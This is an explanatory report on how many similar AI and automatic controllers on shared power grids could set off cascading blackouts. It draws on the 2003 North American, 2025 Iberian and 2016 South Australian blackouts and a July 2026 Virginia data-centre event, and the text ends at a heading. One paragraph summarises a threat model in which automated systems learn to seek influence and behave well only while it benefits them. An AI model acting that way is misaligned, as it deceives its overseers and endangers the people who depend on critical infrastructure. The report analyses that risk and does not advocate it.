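# Cascading Failure Risk When Many AI Controllers Act on Shared Critical Infrastructure

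## AI controllers, shared infrastructure and cascading failure

A cascading failure is a sequence of breakdowns in which each one helps to cause the next. The clearest examples come from power grids. When a line fails, the power it carried shifts to neighbouring lines. Some of those then overload and fail too, and tens of millions of people can lose electricity within minutes. Financial markets, air traffic and cloud computing can fail in similar ways because they also have many separate parts that depend on a few shared resources.

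Machines already take most of the fast actions on a power grid. A controller is a device or program, such as a thermostat, that measures a system and acts on it without waiting for a person. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does based on what it observes. Engineers have traditionally written these policies by hand. An AI controller either has a policy that a learning algorithm derived from data or runs on a language model agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions.

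Companies that buy AI controllers from one vendor, or train their own on much the same data, could end up running the same or similar policies on different parts of one grid. Controllers in such a monoculture may go wrong at the same time. They may also each act reasonably but together cause a disturbance that none would have caused alone. There is little direct evidence on how often this would start a cascade, because few AI controllers have run on grids for long, and most of the useful evidence comes from simpler machines.

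### How a grid stays in balance

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. A mismatch shows up first in the frequency of the alternating current, which is normally 60 cycles per second (60 Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. In a conventional power station, the frequency follows the rotation of the turbines. When customers draw more power than the stations produce, the difference comes from the turbines' kinetic energy, so the turbines slow down and the frequency falls. A surplus speeds them up and raises the frequency.

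A short formula gives the initial pace of the fall:

rate of change of frequency = f₀ × ΔP / (2H)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency and ΔP is the imbalance as a fraction of the capacity of the running generators. H, the inertia constant, is how many seconds the spinning machines could supply that capacity from their motion alone. Suppose a 60 Hz grid with H = 4 seconds loses a power station whose output is 2% of that capacity. The frequency starts to fall at 60 × 0.02 / 8 = 0.15 Hz per second. If nothing intervened, it would reach 59.5 Hz in a little over three seconds. At about that level, North American grids begin automatic load shedding, which cuts off some customers to keep the rest supplied. Solar farms and batteries connect through power electronics and have no heavy spinning parts, so as they replace turbines, H tends to shrink and the same imbalance changes the frequency faster.

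To stop the fall, operators keep generation, storage or demand in reserve to correct sudden imbalances. Part of this reserve responds automatically within seconds, and slower plants then take over. A sudden loss of demand requires the opposite correction. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, issued its highest-level alert over data centres and other computing loads. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reported events in which more than 1,000 megawatts (MW) of such load left the grid within seconds, as quickly as when a large generator fails. In a guideline issued the same month, NERC warned that such drops leave operators almost no time to respond, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026).

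Frequency is nearly the same across a grid, but voltage, the electrical pressure that drives the current, varies from place to place. Heavily loaded lines lower it and lightly loaded lines raise it, so generators and other equipment have to keep it within a certain range at each location. A grid with plenty of generation can still collapse if voltage leaves that range, as happened in the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

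People supervise all this from control rooms. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes about 140 primary and backup transmission control centres in the United States, which process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds. But protection relays act fastest. They disconnect equipment when current, voltage or frequency passes a set limit, often within a fraction of a second. This keeps a line or transformer from burning out, but it happens whether or not the rest of the grid can spare that equipment at the time.

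Failures can cascade because parts that are each safe on their own can form an unsafe whole. Suppose three identical lines connect a power station to a city, each able to carry 500 MW and each carrying 300. If one fails, its load shifts immediately to the other two, which then carry 450 MW each, within their limits. But if each line had been carrying 350 MW, the two survivors would have to carry 525 MW each. They would heat up and sag until one touched a tree or its relay tripped, leaving the last line with 1,050 MW, more than twice its limit. In Ohio, lines sagging into trees contributed to the blackout of August 2003.

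The standard safeguard is the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to keep working after the loss of any single major element. The example satisfies the rule at 300 MW per line but not at 350 MW. For controllers, the rule implies that the capacity each one controls matters as much as the number of controllers. If two hundred 5 MW batteries stop together, the grid loses 1,000 MW. A large grid that holds reserve for the loss of a 1,000 MW power station can probably keep working, provided nothing else has gone wrong. Two thousand such batteries would remove 10,000 MW, ten times that reserve.

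### Three routes to a large failure

Controllers can bring down a grid by three routes, which call for different remedies.

In a common-cause failure, many controllers make the same error because they share a flaw, an input or a setting. For example, a vendor might send every battery it manages a faulty update that treats a missing weather feed as a forecast of bright sun. All of the batteries would then hold back their power on a dark evening when the grid needs it.

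Controllers can together disrupt shared infrastructure even when none of them makes an error. For example, thousands of car chargers each wait for a cheap tariff that begins at midnight, which is the right choice for each owner. They then all switch on within the same second, and the grid's frequency drops.

A cascade begins when one failure pushes another component past its limit. If a controller relieves a crowded power line by sending power over a second line, the second may overload when a storm takes out a third. The relay on the second line then disconnects it, and the power it was carrying shifts to lines further away.

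A remedy for one route may do nothing for another. Using software from five vendors instead of one helps against a bad update, but it does little about the midnight tariff, since all five programs will still start charging at midnight if they follow the same tariff. Spare line capacity slows the spread of failures, whatever started them. Large blackouts usually involve more than one route, with a shared flaw or synchronised response causing the first failures and overloads and relays spreading them.

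### Where the worry comes from

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the general argument its best-known form in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow identified two properties of hazardous systems. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see as they happen. The second is tight coupling, meaning that one event follows another with little slack and little time to intervene. Perrow argued that systems with both properties will occasionally have serious accidents however careful the staff are, and that extra safety devices can make matters worse because they add complexity.

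Perrow classed power grids as tightly coupled but fairly linear, meaning that engineers could mostly trace how one event would lead to another. Controllers with learned policies that nobody can read would weaken the case for calling grids linear. Critics of Perrow's theory, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers of "high-reliability organisations", pointed to air traffic control, aircraft carriers and a Californian electric utility as tightly coupled operations with very good records, which they credited to training, redundancy and a habit of reporting mistakes. The theory also predicts that accidents will happen, but not whether to expect one in ten years or in a thousand.

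The term "monoculture" comes from agriculture, where a single disease can destroy a crop of genetically identical plants. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a shock. In their model, two firms take turns hiring from one pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants by its own imperfect judgement or use a common algorithm that is more accurate than either firm. If both use the algorithm, they underrate the same applicants. If they rank independently, the second firm's judgement adds new information. Under some conditions, the two firms together hire worse people when both use the more accurate algorithm, yet neither gains by giving it up alone.

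Grid control and hiring create a similar incentive, although one firm's bad hire does not overload another firm. Every battery owner can have a good reason to buy the most accurate controller on the market, but no owner bears the harm from the resulting uniformity.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took the idea much further in a 2019 post, "What failure looks like". Christiano imagined a society that hands more and more of its work to automated systems until it could no longer recover from a "correlated automation failure". A local shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack, then causes a few systems to misbehave, which enlarges the disturbance and causes more systems to misbehave. In Christiano's version, many of these systems have learned to seek influence and behave well only while it benefits them. A badly chosen setting would be enough to cause a grid cascade,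 without any such motive. But both cases involve similar systems, heavy dependence on them, and a shock that reaches many at once. Christiano also emphasised recovery, which is the expensive part of a blackout.

### What AI does on grids in late 2026

Forecasting is the most established use. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electricity demand. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes tools that predict, from two hours to a week ahead, how much charge the batteries on the grid will hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. One forecast averages the output of seven machine-learning methods, and a separate neural network covers some extreme weather. According to Verdict, Hydro-Québec has run its AI forecasts alongside an older model so that staff can look into large disagreements. It plans to retire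 the older model once it trusts the new one, which would remove an independent check on the AI forecasts.

A forecast can be a common cause of failure even though it doesn't control equipment. Operators use it to decide how much reserve to hold, and traders and battery owners who buy the same forecast will share its errors.

AI can also advise grid operators. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, by Marot, Bessa and colleagues, drew on a survey conducted from late 2022 to early 2023 of 109 participants in 26 countries, 58 of them system operators. It singled out five uses for their maturity and the interest they attracted: forecasting renewable output, checking whether the grid would survive a given fault, sorting alarms, inspecting equipment from images, and relieving congested lines. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory has since developed eGridGPT,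 a language-model assistant for control rooms, which Choi and colleagues present as a way to support human decisions. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, July 2026) reported that the US Department of Energy was funding AI tools to help manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

When AI only forecasts or advises, a person decides whether to act on its output. How well this protects the grid depends on how much time that person has. ERCOT suggests that language models could one day recommend load shedding during an emergency, and an operator with only a minute to decide may have little basis for refusing. Marot and colleagues cite a similar concern from finance, where heavy reliance on AI has raised fears that people understand the effects of automated decisions less well.

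Software acts without a person mainly when dispatching batteries, and Australia has the best public record of this. Participants in the country's main wholesale market offer power in ten price bands for every five-minute interval, and the market operator accepts the cheapest offers first until supply meets forecast demand. Participants can revise their offers until shortly before each interval. In a consultation paper, the Australian Energy Regulator (AER, 2026) defines auto-bidding as using an algorithm to submit and revise offers "with limited or no human intervention". The algorithm estimates when power will be most valuable, plans when to charge and discharge, submits bids, and carries out the market operator's instructions.

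Every large Australian battery uses some kind of bidding platform, according to Declan Kelly's essay defending the technology in RenewEconomy, *It’s been a bad few months for battery bidding algorithms*. Revised bids rose from 5.4 million in 2020 to 73 million in 2025, an increase that AER's *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026* (2026) attributes mainly to automated bidding. Energy Magazine's *Batteries are disrupting the NEM, pushing out gas in evening peaks* reports that batteries set the price in around 32% of intervals in the first quarter of 2026. The battery fleet passed 9,000 MW in the second quarter, according to Energy-Storage.news' *NEM battery price spreads fall 85% in a year*.

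It is less clear whether these programs are AI controllers in the strict sense. Bidding software commonly feeds a price forecast, which may come from a machine-learning model, into a conventional optimiser that engineers wrote. Fluence, which sells a bidding system called Mosaic, told Australian regulators that the technology in use differs fundamentally from the pricing algorithms that had worried the regulators. The AER asked the industry about the use of AI in bidding in March 2026, but has since put off revising its guideline until a related market reform is settled.

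According to Kelly, these programs should diverge because owners impose their own limits and have different contracts and aims. If most batteries followed one strategy, they would flatten the price spikes they earn from, and an owner who did something else would profit. Price spreads fell 85% in the year to mid-2026, but the fleet grew so fast that they would have narrowed under almost any mix of strategies. Kelly was also responding to a concern about price collusion, and the incentive to differ works over hours and months. It gives much less assurance about what thousands of batteries will do in the same ten seconds. The market operator is a firmer check because it sets each large battery's output for every interval within the network's limits.

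Automated control is also spreading to electricity demand, but more slowly. An Australian reform would let companies bundle household batteries and smart appliances, bid them into the electricity market and follow dispatch instructions. Full operation was due in May 2027, but the market operator has proposed a pause. In the United States, the software firm Utilidata puts chips in electricity meters to read local data 32,000 times a second. Utility Dive reported that a demonstration with the University of Michigan found utilities could use the chip to steady the voltage swings caused by car charging. However, the company says most utilities lack the communications equipment to act on the chip's suggestions.

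Closed-loop AI control of the transmission grid, in which a learned policy switches lines or redirects power without human involvement, appears to be rare or absent. ERCOT lists the closest uses only as possibilities, and a senior manager at the chip maker Nvidia told Utility Dive that humans would stay in the loop for now. Some people, however, wanted NERC's security rules to let AI agents qualify for access as vetted employees do. In February 2026 a writer at Energy Central responded that agents should never control systems that run the grid.

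No public investigation appears to have attributed a blackout to an AI controller. This is limited evidence of safety, because few such controllers have had the power to cause a blackout, and an investigator might struggle to identify one as the cause. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said few utilities could trace an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons afterwards. New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and cited risk in a "growing dependency", according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

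### How large a blackout would have to be

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates that a blackout would cause $100 billion of economic damage if around 100 million people lost power for roughly a week. The paper is about deliberate cyberattacks carried out with the help of AI. Only its damage estimate applies to accidents among AI controllers, because its conclusions about how hard such an attack would be depend on an attacker's ability to coordinate action against dozens to hundreds of targets.

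The estimate works out to about $140 per person per day. At that rate, a one-day outage affecting about 70 million people would cost $10 billion. That is not far above the scale of the 2003 and 2025 blackouts. The rate is rough because a long outage probably costs more per day than a short one, as fuel, water and medicines run out.

Duration therefore separates a bad blackout from a catastrophic one. A cascade spreads in seconds or minutes, and operators have usually restored power to most customers within a day or two. For a blackout to last a week, something has to destroy equipment that is slow to replace or keep knocking the grid down as crews try to restart it. The attacker GovAI describes would do one of these on purpose, while faulty AI controllers would have to do so by accident, for instance by reconnecting thousands of batteries and chargers at once whenever power returned.

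## What blackout investigations found about automatic controls

After a large blackout, investigators use recordings from relays, power stations and control rooms to reconstruct events, often to a fraction of a second. These reconstructions are the most detailed evidence of what automatic controls do while a grid is failing. The official inquiries into the North American blackout of August 2003 and the Iberian blackout of April 2025 are especially thorough. In both blackouts, most of the controls that spread the failure operated as people had set them, although in Spain some of those settings broke the rules.

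### An alarm program that stalled in Ohio

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, interrupting 61,800 MW of demand. Some areas waited four days for power, and estimates of the cost to the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start of the blackout to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy lost track of the state of its grid.

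Operators cannot watch thousands of measurements at once, so a program compares them with preset limits and raises an alarm when one crosses its limit. FirstEnergy's program stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing an alarm. New data piled up behind that alarm and overflowed the memory reserved for incoming data. The rest of the control system kept collecting accurate measurements and sending them to neighbouring companies. But FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm program itself, so its operators took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

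At 14:41 the server running the alarm program failed too. A backup server took over automatically, as designed, but the alarm program was still stalled when it moved to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. A spare machine protects against broken hardware, but here both machines ran the same faulty process.

Each server failure automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the first server at 15:08. Their diagnostics showed every process running, but the alarm program was still frozen, and the staff did not check with the operators. While both servers were down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds.

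Phone calls might have made up for the missing alarms. At 14:32 the neighbouring utility AEP asked about a line that had disconnected and then reconnected itself. FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm for it and did not pursue it. One of them told the computer staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick," but not until 15:42.

The regional coordinator, Midwest ISO, had a problem unrelated to FirstEnergy's servers. Its software for estimating the state of the grid lacked information about a line outage that another utility had not promptly reported, and it gave no usable results until 15:41. Independent faults sometimes coincide, and making controllers more diverse would not prevent that.

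Meanwhile FirstEnergy lost three of the 345-kilovolt (kV) lines that carried bulk power towards Cleveland, each after it touched a tree. The first failed at 15:05 while carrying 44% of its rated load, the second at 15:32 at 88%, and the third at 15:41 at 93%. The Task Force blames FirstEnergy for letting trees grow into space that should have stayed clear, and says the lines would not have sagged dangerously at those loads. Relays correctly disconnected all three lines after detecting real short circuits. The power moved to other routes, and the smaller 138 kV lines serving Cleveland and Akron began to fail at 15:39 under the extra load.

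### Relays that tripped on overload

Until shortly after 16:00 the trouble was confined to Ohio. It spread because of the way in which a common type of line relay detects faults. The relay divides the voltage on a line by the current through it:

apparent impedance = voltage / current

A short circuit makes the current jump and the voltage drop, so the impedance the relay calculates (voltage divided by current) falls sharply. The relay disconnects the line if the impedance stays within a set range for a set time. Most such relays have three ranges, called zones. Zone 1 covers about 80% of the line and acts at once. Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little beyond it, and acts after a slight delay. Zone 3 reaches well past the far end, as a backup in case equipment there fails to clear a fault, and waits one or two seconds. Its longer reach requires a higher impedance threshold, which is closer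 to the impedance of a line carrying a heavy load without a fault.

At 16:05:57 the Sammis–Star line, another 345 kV route into northern Ohio, was carrying about 120% of its rated current, and the voltage at one end was about 91% of normal. Its apparent impedance was therefore about 0.91 / 1.2, or 76% of the value at rated current and normal voltage. This was low enough to fall within the relay's zone 3 setting, so the relay disconnected the line although there was no short circuit. The Task Force wrote that the relay "operated as it was designed to do" and identified this trip as the start of the cascade beyond Ohio.

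Over the next five minutes, zone 3 relays, and zone 2 relays set to reach just as far, tripped another thirteen important lines in Ohio and Michigan. Each trip pushed more power onto the remaining lines and lowered their apparent impedance. The relays shared no software and did not communicate, but engineers had given them similar rules, and one after another they made the same misleading measurement. The Task Force calls these relays "the common mode of failure" that sped up the geographic spread.

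If the relays had not acted, the overloaded lines would have heated and sagged until they touched something, perhaps 20 to 30 minutes later. One 138 kV line had lasted about 20 minutes at 160% to 180% of its normal rating. The investigators thought that a delay of 15 minutes to an hour might have let operators recognise the emergency and cut off some customers. Their modelling indicated that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star trip would have prevented the wider blackout. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for doing this and did not try to do it manually. The relays removed the time in which people could have contained the blackout, though they did not cause it. Many North American regions had already stopped using zone 3 on their largest lines for this reason.

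At 16:10:36 lines across Michigan began to trip. Two seconds later a zone 3 relay disconnected the last 345 kV link between northern Ohio and Pennsylvania. Detroit, Toledo and Cleveland could then draw outside power by only one major route, around the far side of Lake Erie through New York and Ontario. The flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped from a few hundred megawatts to 3,700 MW, and about a second later 2,100 MW was flowing the other way. Relays on the lines between Pennsylvania and New York registered the surge as a fault and opened the lines. By 16:10:45 the Northeast and most of Ontario had separated from the rest of the eastern grid with too little generation to meet demand. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

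At least one automatic control operated wrongly because it relied on indirect evidence. New Brunswick had a scheme to shut down selected generators if the province lost its main line to New England. On 14 August the surge triggered the scheme, which disconnected 380 MW of generation even though the line stayed in service.

Automatic disconnection also limited the blackout. After relays opened the lines between Pennsylvania and New York, much of the continent to the south and west kept its power, and no operator had to decide to separate the two areas. Within the separated area, automatic load shedding helped most of New England keep its power. Fast relays spread the failure in Michigan but stopped it at the Pennsylvania border, so making every control slower or less sensitive would also have weakened the protection that contained the blackout.

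### Rising voltage in Spain and Portugal

High voltage, not overloaded lines, brought down the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Digital Substation reports that the operators' calculations that morning had shown that the grid satisfied the N-1 rule. It also reports that both countries lost all the demand they were serving, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 50 million people lost power, some for 16 hours.

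ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, appointed 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate. They published a 472-page final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's briefing on their findings, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describes the event as Europe's first overvoltage blackout.

Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of the power flow that moves back and forth between equipment without delivering energy. A lightly loaded transmission line produces reactive power, which pushes voltage up. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb it, which brings voltage down. Engineers measure reactive power in megavars (Mvar).

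The trouble began with two sets of oscillations, in which power swung back and forth across the grid. The first lasted from 12:03 to 12:08, at 0.63 cycles per second. Investigators traced it to unstable power electronics in one part of southern Spain, so an automatic control had probably started it. The second, from 12:19 to 12:22, was slower and of a more familiar kind, in which distant regions of Europe swing against each other.

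French and Spanish operators calmed both oscillations by reducing Spain's exports and reconnecting lines, but these steps also reduced the load on each line, which raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the oscillations pulled voltage down, and they could reconnect them only by hand. ENTSO-E estimates that about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use at 12:32.

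Many Spanish wind and solar plants could not help, because Spanish rules had them run at a fixed power factor. Each absorbed reactive power in constant proportion to the active power, or useful output, that it delivered:

reactive power absorbed = k × active power delivered

If k is 0.2, plants that cut their output by 500 MW, perhaps because their market schedules changed, absorb 100 Mvar less, whatever the voltage is. A controller in voltage control mode measures the voltage and absorbs more reactive power as it rises. The fixed-ratio controllers did what the rules required, and together they pushed voltage up when it was already rising.

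Conventional power stations were supposed to regulate voltage, but several large ones delivered the required reactive power less than 75% of the time. The rules set no required response speed and no financial penalty for falling short. Power Magazine reports that in several cases the stations' settings seem to have followed the manufacturers' defaults. Such defaults can make many machines behave alike without anyone deciding that they should.

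From 12:32:00 the voltage climbed and plants began to disconnect. The sequence below combines the accounts of Power Magazine, ENTSO-E and Digital Substation.

| Time | What happened | What the control responded to |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW, and smaller wind and solar units by 208 MW | Partly schedules and prices; some causes unknown |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW | High voltage |
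| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar plant disconnected near Badajoz | High voltage |
| 12:33:17–18 | A further 928 MW of wind and solar disconnected in several provinces | High voltage, where records exist |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe; load shedding was under way | Low frequency |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France opened | Loss of synchronism |
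| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, still holding a constant power setting, disconnected | Collapse of the grid around it |
| 12:33:29 | Both countries were dark | |

Each disconnection raised the voltage because the lost plant stopped absorbing reactive power and because the loss of its active power left some transmission lines more lightly loaded. The higher voltage then reached the relay setting of another plant, which disconnected and raised the voltage again. Rooftop solar panels added to the rise. Many switched off because of the high voltage, so homes drew more power from the transmission grid, and the changed flows further reduced the load on some lines.

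A chain of overvoltage disconnections continues as long as each one raises the voltage past the next relay's setting. In Spain, the voltage had very little room to rise before that happened. Elsewhere in Europe, a 400 kV grid normally operates between 380 and 420 kV, but Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kV. According to Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, the rules also let generators disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. Some generators could therefore disconnect as soon as the grid reached its permitted maximum.

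Some plants disconnected even earlier. *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, in Modern Power Systems, reports that the Granada transformer tripped on high voltage when its 400 kV side was at only 417.9 kV. Voltage can differ between the two sides of a transformer, and some relays measured it away from the plant's grid connection. Others had no time delay, so a brief spike was enough to trip them. These relays protected the owner's equipment as set, but their settings were wrong for the grid. Digital Substation counts at least ten trips that broke the applicable requirements.

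The emergency controls worked as designed. Load shedding began automatically in Spain and Portugal when frequency fell, but it failed because engineers had built it for a shortage of generation. Here the shortage resulted from high voltage, which load shedding does not correct. Cutting off customers can even raise voltage, because it reduces the load on the lines. The panel's simulations indicated that more reactive power reserve could have prevented the cascade. More inertia would not have kept the two countries synchronized with the rest of Europe.

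In Spain, the voltage stayed more than 10% above its nominal value for 16 seconds, according to a passage of the final report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (gruizlegal, 2026). The official scale for classifying European grid incidents counts a voltage violation of this size only if it lasts longer than 30 seconds, so the rise did not count. None of the earlier oscillations counted as a violation either.

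### The dispute over blame

In findings published in June 2025, Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), put much of the responsibility on the power stations. It described some plants' disconnections as incorrect and called for providers of voltage control to meet their obligations. It maintained that load shedding on its own transmission grid had worked correctly. Aelec, the association of Spain's large utilities, replied that controlling voltage was the operator's job and that Red Eléctrica had scheduled too few conventional plants for the day. The Spanish government's report, also from June 2025, found fault on both sides.

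The European panel's findings support parts of each account. Conventional generators delivered too little voltage control, and some plants disconnected when they should have stayed connected. But the operator relied on manually switched reactors, and the national rules allowed both the high voltage limit and the fixed power factor. The panel left the question of liability to the national authorities. ENTSO-E's president, Damian Cortinas, told reporters that there was "no single cause", according to Euronews (2026). Red Eléctrica continued to deny wrongdoing after the final report, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*.

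Some panel members worked for organisations involved in the dispute. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists a Red Eléctrica employee and three people from the Spanish regulator among the members, although experts from the Austrian and Hungarian operators led the work. A reader might therefore treat the panel's judgement of Red Eléctrica and the regulator with some caution. Its account of the physical sequence of events is easier to trust, because the parties disagree mainly about who should have interrupted it.

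The most troubling part of the Spanish case for a grid with many AI controllers is that plants could obey the rules and still be dangerous together. A regulator could have inspected every fixed-power-factor plant separately and passed them all. To find the danger, an inspector would have had to simulate the whole fleet during a fast voltage rise.

### A hidden limit in South Australia

A smaller blackout shows how a shared setting can go unnoticed. On 28 September 2016, tornadoes with winds of 190 to 260 km/h struck South Australia, and two of them damaged transmission lines about 170 km apart at almost the same time. A minister told the Parliament of South Australia (2017) that the resulting faults caused six voltage dips on the state's grid.

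The wind turbines kept running through the first brief voltage dips, as they are supposed to. But software at eight wind farms cut the turbines' output once the number of dips within two minutes exceeded a preset limit. Output fell by 456 MW in less than seven seconds, according to passages of the market operator AEMO's report quoted in InDaily's *Blackout final report* (2017). Extra power flowed in over the main link from neighbouring Victoria to replace it, the link disconnected to prevent damage, and all of South Australia lost power. According to SBS's *SA's blackout*, AEMO concluded that the state could have avoided the blackout if the wind farms had kept running.

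AEMO had not known about the limit. None of the simulation models it had received from wind farms included the limit, and AEMO found no record anywhere of the feature acting this way before. The turbines would have passed a test that applied one dip at a time. Only a rapid series of dips triggered the limit, which affected most of the wind farms together because they had experienced the same six dips.

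AEMO could at least have found this rule by reading the turbine software. A learned policy may contain a similar limit that no engineer wrote and that even the vendor may not know about. Testing the policy with single faults would give little assurance about how it responds to repeated ones.

### The limits of post-mortems

Investigators can be confident about how these failures spread because they can test their explanations. For the 2003 blackout, engineers simulated the eastern grid at 240 steps per second and compared the results with recorded flows and voltages. The simulation closely matched the records up to 16:10:40, which gives some support to the estimate that cutting 1,500 MW of demand would have been enough to prevent the blackout. For the chaotic minutes afterwards, the Task Force could offer only its best hypotheses and doubted that anyone would ever fully prove them.

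The Spanish records had larger gaps. Some plants disconnected before the collapse without leaving a usable fault recording, so the panel never learned why. Clocks at different sites did not agree closely enough to establish the exact order of some events. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* quotes the panel's admissions of both problems and questions how complete its account of the causes can be. For rooftop solar, the panel relied partly on figures that two inverter manufacturers volunteered, according to pv magazine. The missing records are from the first minute of the voltage rise, when a correction might still have worked.

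A more basic weakness is that official inquiries of this kind follow only large failures. To estimate how likely a shared flaw is to start a cascade, one would need to know how often grids with that flaw came under similar stress:

risk per stressful event = cascades / all occasions on which the flaw met similar stress

A blackout report documents one case in which automatic controls contributed to a cascade, but gives almost no information about how often the same controls operated in similar conditions without one. Relays with zone 3 settings had protected lines for years, and most hot afternoons passed without a cascade. Nobody counted the days when voltage in Spain rose and then settled. The European panel recommended that operators also investigate unexpected disconnections during normal operation, which would begin to show how often these happen without a blackout.

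An inquiry that starts from a disaster will find broken rules and poor practice, but the same faults may be just as common where no disaster occurred. A specialist study for the investigation of the 2003 blackout found that FirstEnergy's tree-trimming was within the normal range for the industry. The three lines that failed had no known lasting outages caused by trees in the preceding two and a half years. Overgrown trees were clearly a cause of the blackout, but they would have been a poor way to predict which utility would cause a major blackout.

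The controls in all three blackouts followed rules that people had written, so the findings may apply only in part to AI controllers. A line pushes voltage up when it loses load, whatever software disconnected the power station, and a thousand learned policies that cut output at the same voltage would do the same damage as a thousand relays. But the inquiries don't show how often learned policies would converge on one threshold. Such policies might vary more than factory settings do, or respond more gradually, and either would make a sudden mass disconnection less likely. They might also fail in ways that no fixed rule would.

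Learned controllers would also make blackouts harder to investigate. An investigator can look up a relay's threshold and check whether the relay acted as designed. To check a learned controller, the investigator would have to replay the event with the same version of the model and the exact inputs it received. In Spain, some plant owners could not supply even an ordinary fault recording.

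## Incidents in which many identical settings tripped together

Blackout inquiries leave out near misses, in which many devices disconnected at once but the grid survived. The largest recent ones happened in Northern Virginia, where the devices belonged to data centres. Earlier ones in California and Texas involved solar inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid. The devices had many owners but responded to disturbances in much the same way.

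### Northern Virginia, July 2026

Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres. The utility Dominion Energy owns the local transmission lines, and PJM operates the wider grid, which serves 67 million people from Washington to Chicago. Computers can crash if they lose power for a few hundredths of a second, so data centres have uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs), which switch to batteries almost instantly, and backup generators for longer outages.

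At 07:56 on 22 July 2026, a wire on one of Dominion's 230 kV lines pulled out of its fitting, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the fitting overheat. Relays detected the short circuit and opened the line breakers within two to three cycles of the current, or about 50 milliseconds at most. The breakers reclosed automatically in case the fault had cleared. It had not, so they opened again, and after several more attempts they locked open. The timeline below comes from *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a set of PJM and Dominion slides that labels Dominion's findings preliminary.

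| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | The line opened, reclosed at once and opened again |
| 07:56:25 and 07:56:30 | Each end of the line reclosed in turn and reopened |
| 07:56:33 | Data centres drawing 2,970 MW moved to backup power |
| 07:57:25 and 07:57:30 | Each end reclosed once more and locked open |
| 07:57:40 | Data centres drawing another 1,099 MW moved to backup power |
| 07:57:40 to 07:59:55 | Three capacitor banks disconnected and two reactors connected, which lowered the voltage |

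The data centres' own control systems disconnected them, according to a Dominion statement in McLaughlin's Reuters report. No relay misoperated and no line breaker stuck.

The first loss left the local lines lightly loaded, which raised the voltage, as in Spain. PJM attributes the second loss to this high voltage. If PJM is right, the event was a short cascade, in which one group of disconnections caused the next. Further voltage dips may have caused the second loss instead, or contributed to it, because in Dominion's timeline it came just after two more reclosing attempts, each of which would have made the voltage dip again.

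Power stations were now producing almost 4,000 MW more than customers were using, and frequency rose to 60.092 Hz. PJM's operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, while the standard allows 30. The data centres returned to the grid within half an hour. Ting Labs, which measures power quality with 1.4 million sensors, recorded the disturbance across the whole eastern grid and found that the strongest effects lasted about two minutes.

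The two losses add up to 4,069 MW, more than the roughly 3,800 MW that PJM reported in August. PJM's figure is the fall in demand across its whole territory, which was 3,779 MW (from 99,984 to 96,205 MW). Demand in Dominion's area fell by 3,869 MW, and by November PJM (2026) was giving the total as nearly 3,900 MW. The net fall could be smaller than the sum of the losses if some data centres in the first group reconnected before the second group disconnected. But the slides do not reconcile the figures, and the times also conflict, because PJM took its low reading at 07:56:45, almost a minute before the second loss in Dominion's timeline. The safest estimate is that between 3,800 and 4,100 MW left the grid.

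### How close it came to something worse

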